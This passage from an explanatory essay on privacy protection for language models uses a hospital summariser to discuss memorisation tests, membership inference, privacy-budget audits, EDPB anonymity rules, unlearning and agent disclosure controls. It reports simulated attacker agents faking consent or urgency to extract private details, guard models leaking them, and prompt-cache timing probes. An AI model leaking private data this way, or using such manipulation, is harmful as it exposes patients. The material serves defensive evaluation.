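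Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule. The hospital scores each note by the probability that the model reproduces a passage from it. If it has 999 held-back notes and accepts a false positive rate of 1%, it claims memorisation only for a training note that scores higher than the tenth-highest held-back note. With 99 held-back notes, the lowest false positive rate it could set would be 1%. The rate applies to each note separately, so if the hospital tested 5,000 notes that the model hadn't memorised, it would expect about 50 false claims.

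The held-back notes have to resemble the training notes. Cooper and colleagues' two sets of Wikipedia passages differ in date, much like those in the discredited membership test, although they chose neighbouring years and acknowledge that the match can only be a best effort. The hospital can get a closer match by setting notes aside at random before training. It should select them by patient, so that a paragraph copied between a patient's notes doesn't appear in both sets.

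Cooper and colleagues also measured how much of a single book Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, using a newer book by the same author for comparison. By this standard, it had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the probability threshold was so low that some of these passages had almost no chance of ever appearing. If a passage has probability p in each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻²¹, a user who sent a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of getting the passage. A user could extract only 12.3% of the book exactly within 100,000 queries, or 18.7% with a few tokens wrong. Cooper and colleagues want researchers to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and can be extracted within a realistic number of queries.

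A single query can miss a serious leak. If the model gives a sentence about Mrs Keller's hepatitis a probability of one in a thousand, one query will almost certainly not produce it, but 3,000 queries have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

Membership inference is no substitute for this test, because an attacker can detect that a note was in the training data even when the note is very hard to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently flagged as training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

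Commercial models have released training text. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that researchers used a short passage to extract entire copyrighted books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, and that others recovered training text from earlier versions of ChatGPT despite its safeguards. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that extraction is easier when models are larger and text is repeated in the training data. Removing duplicates makes extraction harder, but Krčo and colleagues note that models also memorise text from passages that are only loosely similar.

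In their clinical studies, Szep et al. and Ronaghi et al. both accounted for guessing and found leaks that it could not explain.

If the hospital finds such a leak, it can retrain the model without the note or try unlearning, which adjusts the weights to make a chosen passage less probable. In the method Saha and Sinha describe, a passage counts as forgotten once the model reproduces it less well than it reproduces unseen text on average. Citing earlier research, they also warn that removing one person's data can expose someone else's, because a record that was safe from membership inference may become vulnerable when the data around it changes. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the tests for everyone, including patients whose records passed the first time.

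### Checking a privacy budget

If the hospital trained its model with differential privacy, it can use these attacks to check the claimed budget. With a budget of ε for each note, the usual limit of e^ε also applies to an attack's verdict, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

(The small probability δ adds a negligible amount.) The guarantee also limits the opposite error, which matters at high budgets: the share of training notes that the attack misses must be at least (1 − false positive rate) / e^ε. Together, they give these limits for an attack with a false positive rate of 1%:

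| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

At ε = 1, even a perfect attacker can learn little from the model. At ε = 5, the guarantee does not rule out an almost perfect attack, so any protection has to come from how hard such an attack is to carry out. Google's first keyboard model with a formal privacy budget had an ε of 8.9.

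The calculation also works in reverse. If an attack finds 20% of the training notes at a false positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least ln(20), or 3.0. If the developer promised ε = 1, the proof or the program must contain a mistake. Such an audit could have caught errors like the one in ADePT without anyone reading the proof.

The test needs a large enough sample. If the hospital had flagged 20 of 100 training notes and 1 of 100 others, the true rates could plausibly be 13% and 5%, and it could claim only that ε is at least about 0.8. With 10,000 notes in each group and the same percentages, it could claim that ε is at least about 2.8. The test also has to use the same unit as the privacy budget. If the hospital plants the same code in 12 notes, the model could memorise it fully without violating a budget of ε = 1 per note.

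A failed attack does not set an upper limit on ε. If an attack finds 1% of the training notes at a false positive rate of 1%, it does no better than chance and shows only that ε is at least 0. The true value could be very large. Suppose the model outputs Mrs Keller's note whenever a prompt contains her date of birth and the date of her last visit, but otherwise responds as if the note had not been in its training data. Every test without those two dates would perform at chance, even though the model gives her no protection. The proof behind a privacy budget, by contrast, covers every possible attack.

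### When the law treats a model as anonymous

These tests have legal weight in Europe because the GDPR doesn't apply to a model that counts as anonymous. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case.

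A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in its training data: that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. The developer has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model built specifically to provide information about people in its training data cannot qualify.

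The EDPB tells regulators to check how often and how well a developer has tested the model against attacks such as membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training text. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* is one of the papers it cites. Regulators should also check how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and what it documented.

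The hospital might need less testing for a summariser that only its employees can use than for one it publishes, because the public could try many more ways to extract its training data. A filter that blocks names in the answers would help against someone who only queries the model, but not against someone who obtained a copy of the weights.

The opinion relied on criteria from 2014, which the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 would replace. Under the draft, data can safely count as anonymous if no record contains a unique combination of details, nobody can link the data to other information about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from it. Data that fails any of these three tests may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis. At the same time, the EDPB released separate draft guidelines on collecting web text for generative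 AI, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*.

The third test is the most relevant to a trained model, and the EDPB suggests a way to check it when nobody can trace how an inference came about. The hospital would train one model on all the records and another on all but Mrs Keller's, then try the same inference on both. If both models output hepatitis B because the prompt mentions tenofovir, the inference comes from general medical knowledge, which is allowed. If only the model trained on her notes links her to the disease, the inference depends on her data.

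This is close to the comparison in the definition of differential privacy, but the hospital would have to make it by experiment. The draft also requires the protection to work for every individual, so good average protection would not be enough. Retraining the model once for each of several thousand patients would be impractical. LiRA's design suggests a shortcut. The hospital could fine-tune 128 models, each on a random half of its patients. About 64 would be trained on Mrs Keller's notes and about 64 would not, and the same would be true for every other patient. It is an open question whether a regulator would accept models trained on half the patients as evidence about the real one.

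## Sorting methods that fit more than one family

The hospital can't reliably judge what a method will do for it from the method's family. Sousa and Kern list an attack on encrypted search among the trusted methods, and they place works on gender stereotypes in all three families. The hospital can learn more by asking three questions, which also work for methods newer than the review.

### Three questions for any method

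1. Does the method change the text or its vectors, change the computation, or only observe?
2. When does it act: before the text leaves its owner, during training, during inference, or afterwards?
3. Who learns less because of it?

A method is classed as data safeguarding if it changes text or vectors before anyone else receives them, as trusted if it changes the computation, and as verification if it only observes. If a method does more than one of these things, the stage at which it acts helps to classify it and also affects who can use it. A hospital that buys embeddings from a company can add noise to them, but it cannot change how the company trained the encoder.

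The most useful question for the hospital is who learns less because of the method. The answer should be someone who could otherwise look at Mrs Keller's note: the holder of a shared file, the company that stores the vectors, the coordinator of joint training, the operator of the server, or a person who questions the finished model. If nobody learns less, the method is a test, an attack, or a remedy for a problem other than lost privacy.

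The table applies the questions to eleven methods. An asterisk marks each method whose answers differ from the review or leave its placement in doubt.

| Method | What it does | When | Who learns less | Family by these answers | Family in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Changes the text | Before sharing | Whoever holds the file | Data safeguarding | Data safeguarding |
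| Noise added to words | Changes the text | Before sharing | Whoever receives the text | Data safeguarding | Data safeguarding |
| Noise added to training updates | Changes the computation | Training | Anyone who questions the finished model | Trusted | Trusted |
| Adversarial training | Changes the computation, and through it the vectors | Training | Whoever receives the vectors | Trusted or data safeguarding | Data safeguarding* |
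| TextHide | Changes the vectors | Training | The coordinator, until researchers broke it | Data safeguarding | Trusted* |
| Neutralising gender in word vectors | Changes the vectors | Before use | Nobody | None | Data safeguarding* |
| Encrypted search | Changes the computation | Each search | The storage company | Trusted | Trusted |
| Planting files in encrypted search | Adds files and observes | Each search | Nobody | Verification | Trusted* |
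| Martinelli and colleagues' detector | Only observes | Before sharing | Nobody, until someone removes the passages | Verification | Trusted* |
| Authorship attribution | Only observes | Once someone has the text | Nobody | Verification or an attack | Verification* |
| Planted secrets | Only observes | After training | Nobody, until the hospital fixes the model | Verification | Verification |

### Where the placements are disputed

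Differential privacy appears in two families, depending on where developers add the noise. Sousa and Kern put four works on differential privacy in a separate group among the data safeguarding methods. They put another work, which adds noise to words, under representation learning, and three that add noise to training updates under federated learning.

This split makes sense because adding noise to the words protects Mrs Keller from whoever receives the text, while adding noise during training protects her only from people who have the model or its updates. A vendor who says only that a product "uses differential privacy" hasn't said which of these protections it provides.

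Melamud and Shivade's work on synthetic clinical notes may not belong with the other three works in the group. In the review's table, its protective technology is a score that estimates how much private information the notes reveal. Calculating this score does not hide anything, so it is closer to verification.

Adversarial training is harder to place because Sousa and Kern describe data safeguarding as technology that developers run before training and inference, while Li, Baldwin and Cohn trained their encoder against an attacker at the same time as the classifier that predicted ratings. Friedrich and colleagues' 2019 method fits the description better, since the protection is in place before anyone trains on the private records. The researchers train the encoder on public text, and hospitals then use it to turn their private records into vectors. The hospitals pool only these vectors to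 train a de-identification system.

TextHide disguises vectors like a data safeguarding method, but its developers designed it for federated learning, so it counts as a trusted method. TextHide and adversarial training could both reasonably go under data safeguarding, since other parties should receive only altered vectors or what training produces from them. A hospital using adversarial training would still need to consider the timing, because the method requires the encoder's weights and notes labeled with the attributes the hospital wants to hide.

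Martinelli and colleagues (2020) find sensitive passages in legal and medical documents. They represent unlabelled documents with word vectors and combine a name tagger with topic extraction to mark the passages that should be hidden. This reduces the work for officials who would otherwise mark them by hand. Sousa and Kern classify the method as transfer learning because it carries knowledge from general text to a specialised field, although their table lists its technology as "sensitive information detection".

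The system belongs in verification under the three questions, next to Neerbek's detector. If the hospital then deletes what the system marked, the whole procedure becomes de-identification. Dernoncourt and colleagues' tagger, which the review classes as data safeguarding, also only labels words. The procedure becomes de-identification, and protects Mrs Keller, once another program replaces those words.

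Liu and Wang's work on planted files is easier to place. It is in the encryption group because its subject is encrypted search, but it does not limit what anyone can learn. It would fit better with the other attacks in the verification family. Moving it would leave only one work in the encryption group, by Dai and colleagues.

Whether authorship attribution protects privacy depends on who runs it. A hospital can use it as a test by trying to identify the patients or writers behind its own redacted notes and holding back any notes it can trace. A stranger who runs the same program on a patients' forum is attacking the patients' privacy. Sousa and Kern acknowledge both uses, and list plagiarism, phishing and harassment among the problems it can help investigate. But their table gives "feature extraction" as the privacy-enhancing technology in most of these works, and extracting features of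 someone's style does not protect that person. Fernandes and colleagues (2019), whose method belongs to another family, do protect authors by adding noise to word counts, which hides an author's style while keeping the topic recognisable.

### Bias and attacks in a review of privacy

By a count from the review's tables, 16 of the 63 works are mainly about bias. Of those 16, six are data safeguarding methods, one is a trusted method and nine are verification methods.

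Three works on gender in word vectors show how this happened. Bolukbasi and colleagues remove a gender direction from finished vectors, which makes their work data safeguarding. Zhao and colleagues (2018) confine gender to certain positions in the vector during training, so theirs is a trusted method. Gonen and Goldberg test both kinds of vector and find that the bias remains, so their work falls under verification, in the category "detection of confidential information". The classification correctly sorts all three by when they are applied, but none of them protects private information.

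The count of 16 is conservative. It leaves out works that hide attributes such as gender partly for fairness, including those by Lyu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. It also leaves out Caragea and colleagues' study of double-blind review, which Sousa and Kern mention as an example of research on bias because reviewers who recognise a famous author may judge the paper more kindly.

| What the 22 verification works study | Works |
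|---|---|
| Bias in word vectors or language models | 9 |
| Who wrote a text or program | 6 |
| Sensitive content or leaks | 7 |

A hospital that turned to the verification family for help with Mrs Keller's note would therefore find seven works about its problem.

Sousa and Kern include fairness partly because a biased system often relies on private attributes such as gender, which an attacker may also recover from the vectors the system uses. Adversarial training can address both problems. They class some bias tests as compliance checks because discrimination can break the law. They add that a model's predictions can still be biased when technology protects its data, so they want methods that are both private and fair.

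That last argument also supports keeping the two apart. If a system can protect privacy perfectly and still discriminate, fairness needs its own methods and tests. *Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, an OECD report (Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds, 2023), likewise notes that such technologies do not necessarily address bias in the original data. Debiasing also fits badly with the definition Sousa and Kern use, in which privacy-enhancing technologies limit personal data or its processing. Neutralising the vector for "judge", for example, does not reduce the information it contains about Mrs Keller.

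It is better to sort these methods by whether they make a real person's attribute harder to learn. Elazar and Goldberg's attempt to hide the race of people who wrote tweets therefore counts as privacy protection, even though it may also make decisions fairer. Moving "nurse" away from "she" in word embeddings doesn't count, because it hides nothing about a real person.

The case for including attacks as verification methods is stronger. Sousa and Kern present them as a way to check how easily a model leaks private data, and a hospital can hardly check this without attacking its own model. But an attack doesn't protect data until someone acts on the result, and publishing the attack may help real attackers. It seems reasonable to keep attacks in the verification family but label them as attacks.

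Leaving out the 16 bias works and moving the works by Martinelli and by Liu and Wang to verification would still leave data safeguarding as the largest family, with 21 works, followed by verification with 15 and trusted methods with 11. Eight of those 15 verification works, including Martinelli's detector, would be about sensitive content or leaks, compared with 7 of 22 in the review.

### Removing a text from a trained model

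The review leaves out some methods, including protected hardware and machine unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on a certain text.

Suppose Mrs Keller asks the hospital to delete her data. The hospital can erase her note from its files, but the summariser's weights may still contain parts of it. Retraining without the note would solve the problem but might take days. Unlearning instead makes a small change to the existing weights.

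In the version that Saha and Sinha describe, the developer reverses ordinary training for the chosen text. The loss for a passage of T tokens is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Ordinary training lowers L. Unlearning raises it. If the model gives "hepatitis" a probability of 90% at its place in Mrs Keller's note, that word adds 0.105 to the loss. Pushing the probability down to 1% raises this to 4.6.

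The loss can rise without limit, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop. Two measures provide it:

- Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model's favourite guess gets right. The sentence about Mrs Keller has 15 words, so a model that works in whole words has 14 to guess after the first. If it gets 12 right, it scores 86%.
- Extraction likelihood starts the model at each point in the passage, lets it continue, and measures how many short word sequences in its answers also occur in the rest of the passage.

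The developer stops when both scores fall below the average for texts the model has not trained on. If the average memorisation accuracy on such texts is 36%, the model may guess at most 5 of the 14 words correctly.

Unlearning takes little compute, whereas a hospital that relies on redaction has to retrain the model each time it finds another passage to remove. Saha and Sinha report that unlearning usually does little harm to the model's other abilities and sometimes improves them. But it poses a risk to other people in the data, and they point out that researchers have not thoroughly compared it with newer forms of differentially private training.

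The stopping rule could also miss a passage that the model would still produce once in a thousand attempts, because both measures, as defined, check one answer at each starting point. If Mrs Keller has 12 notes, unlearning a sentence from one may leave her diagnosis in the weights through the other 11.

Unlearning changes a model after training so that people who query it learn less. It doesn't fit any of the three families. Verification methods are also applied after training, but they only observe the model, and trusted methods protect text during training or inference.

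### Controlling what an agent discloses

The review also predates agents, language models that use tools such as databases and email to carry out a task. Suppose Mrs Keller's personal agent has read her discharge letter, and a court clerk writes to ask when she will be back and what is wrong with her. The agent should give the date but not the diagnosis. Redacting the diagnosis from the letter would not work if the agent also needs it to book her a liver check-up.

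Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, sort the field by where an agent handles data: databases, files, searchable document collections, outside tools, the agent's own memory, and messages to other agents. Private details can leak at each of these places, often before the agent answers. For example, an agent looking for a specialist might include "hepatitis B" in a web search.

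The 2022 review has no group for several of the controls they survey. Access control stops the agent from opening the letter. Information-flow control lets the agent read the letter but labels the diagnosis, for example as "doctors only". The label stays on the diagnosis when the agent copies it into a summary or its memory, and a separate program blocks any labelled information from reaching the clerk.

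Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that only information-flow control addresses two of the risks with the least protection: secrets that someone pieces together from several harmless answers, and inferences that build up over several sessions. They found no control that meets the duty to delete information from an agent's memory. Unlearning wouldn't help, because it changes the model's weights, and the memory is stored separately.

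Other controls are meant to improve the agent's judgement. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three such controls in simulated conversations. One agent received some details it could share and some it should keep private, and another agent tried to get all of them. Prompting gives the first agent a fixed privacy instruction at the start. Guarding has a second model approve or block each message. Instructing has a second model read the latest input and advise the agent before it writes anything.

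The table gives averages for 15 scenarios. The last column is for attackers that had searched for better tactics, such as claiming to have consent or faking urgency.

| Defence | Private details withheld | Permitted details shared | Private details withheld from the stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 81.2% | 8.8% |
| Prompting | 48.1% | 73.1% | 11.8% |
| Guarding | 47.0% | 82.0% | 19.6% |
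| Instructing | 75.9% | 86.9% | 38.1% |

The guard often let private details through because nobody had blocked an earlier message containing them, and it treated this as evidence that sharing them was acceptable. Wen and colleagues write that no defence reduced helpfulness against the ordinary attacker, but prompting cut the share of permitted details by eight percentage points.

They then trained the instructing model on conversations in which it had failed. In new scenarios, the agent withheld 94.2% of private details and shared 80.6% of permitted ones. Against the stronger attacker, it withheld 79.5% of private details. The conversations were simulated and another language model judged what had leaked, so the figures are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how a real assistant would behave.

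These controls would count as trusted methods because they change the computation during inference, but the trusted family mainly protects text from whoever does the computing. Mrs Keller may trust the computer completely, and the controls are meant to limit what the clerk learns.

### The same methods under other schemes

Other researchers have sorted much the same technology differently. Boulemtafes and colleagues (2020), whose scheme Sousa and Kern summarise, classified 45 methods for deep learning in general on four levels: the task (training, using or releasing a model), whether the learning is individual or collaborative, the role of the server, and the technology. Three hospitals training a summariser together would look under collaborative learning, and a hospital that wants to publish its model would look under model release. The scheme is most helpful to someone who already knows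 how the work will be divided and needs a suitable technology.

The OECD report groups privacy methods into four categories for lawmakers and regulators. Data obfuscation covers anonymisation, synthetic data and differential privacy, wherever the noise is added. Encrypted data processing includes homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and protected hardware, although a model running inside protected hardware works on unencrypted text. The third category is federated and distributed analytics. The fourth is data accountability, which includes tools that let people set rules for how their data is used.

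With these categories, a regulator can ask which legal principle a technology supports. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Reynolds also use them to show a conflict between encryption and data protection principles, which require data to be accurate and relevant. A hospital that trains on encrypted notes may be unable to check whether they are. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* instead sorts technologies by purpose, separating those that protect the data going into a model from those that allow the model to be developed and shared confidentially. Protected hardware appears under both purposes, so these categories also overlap.

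A shorter scheme sorts methods by whether they protect what goes into a computation or what comes out. ISACA's *Exploring Practical Considerations and Applications for Privacy Enhancing Technologies* attributes it to a United Nations guide. Input privacy means that parties can contribute data without the others reading it, and output privacy limits what someone can work out from the result. The distinction helps explain why encryption doesn't prevent memorisation, since encryption gives Mrs Keller input privacy during training but no output privacy.

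Trask and colleagues (2020) add input verification, which checks that the data are what the contributor says they are, and output verification, which checks that the agreed computation took place. They use "verification" differently from Sousa and Kern. Attestation helps with output verification because it shows which program ran. Searching a model for planted secrets measures output privacy.

Surveys of language models often follow the stages of a model's life. Saha and Sinha's four groups can be read this way, with preprocessing before training, differential privacy during it, unlearning afterwards, and private representations at inference. This order helps a hospital see what it can still do. If it has already trained the summariser, redacting the notes will help only if it retrains it. Differential privacy is split here too, between preprocessing and training, because Saha and Sinha treat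 SanText, which replaces words under a privacy budget, as preprocessing.

In *Privacy Preservation in Textual Data*, Lim-Apo and Canedo grouped 86 studies by technique. Anonymisation was the most common, with ten studies, followed by de-identification with eight, and federated learning and differential privacy with four each. The counts show what researchers work on, but the groups are less useful for choosing a method, because one of them combines cryptography with techniques that transform the data. A redacted note and an encrypted one would be in the same group, although anyone can read the redacted one.

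The table places eight methods in four of these schemes.

| Method | Sousa and Kern | OECD, 2023 | Input and output | Saha and Sinha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Data safeguarding | Data obfuscation | Input privacy for a prompt, output privacy for a published file | Preprocessing |
| Noise added to words | Data safeguarding | Data obfuscation | The same as redaction | Preprocessing |
| Noise added during training | Trusted | Data obfuscation | Output privacy | Differential privacy |
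| Federated learning | Trusted | Federated analytics | Input privacy | No group |
| Encrypted inference | Trusted | Encrypted processing | Input privacy | No group |
| Protected hardware | No group | Encrypted processing | Input privacy and output verification | No group |
| Unlearning | No group | No group | Output privacy | Unlearning |
| Test for memorised text | Verification | No group | Measures output privacy | No group |

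### What a customer can use without the provider

None of these schemes shows whether the hospital could put a method into use. In a November 2026 study of models that companies offer as online services, Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies, including 50 defences, and recorded whether a customer could adopt each defence without the provider's help. Many of the 50 protect against misuse of the model rather than loss of privacy.

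They also recorded what kind of guarantee each defence gives:

| Guarantee | Defences | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic | 9 | A mathematical proof under stated assumptions |
| Hardware | 2 | Isolation by the chip |
| Differential privacy | 8 | A privacy budget |
| Statistical | 6 | A test with known error rates |
| Structural | 5 | A design that rules out certain attacks |
| Empirical | 20 | Experiments alone |

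Customers can adopt six of the 20 defences against the provider on their own, but none of the ten that are cryptographic or hardware-based. Five of the six alter the prompt or keep its sensitive parts on the customer's own machine. The sixth checks whether the provider is running the model it advertises, by comparing samples of the service's answers with samples from a reference copy of the model. This check doesn't hide anything in Mrs Keller's note.

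A hospital that uses an ordinary online service can protect its notes from the provider only by changing what it sends. This doesn't apply to a hospital that rents a protected machine and runs an open model on it, because the hospital then takes over much of the provider's role.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a guarantee for one part of a service may fail when other parts are added. Many services save intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same words, so the second answer arrives faster. Another customer could send guesses such as "Mrs Keller, 47, a judge" and time the answers to find out whether the hospital had sent the same words. In a late 2024 audit, researchers detected this reuse at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared the saved results between customers.

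If a service ran such software inside protected hardware, the attestation would be valid and the operator might learn nothing, but another customer could still confirm part of the note. None of the 120 studies tested how protections in different parts of a service work together. Even after the hospital had established who learns less under each method, it would therefore have to ask the same question about the service as a whole.
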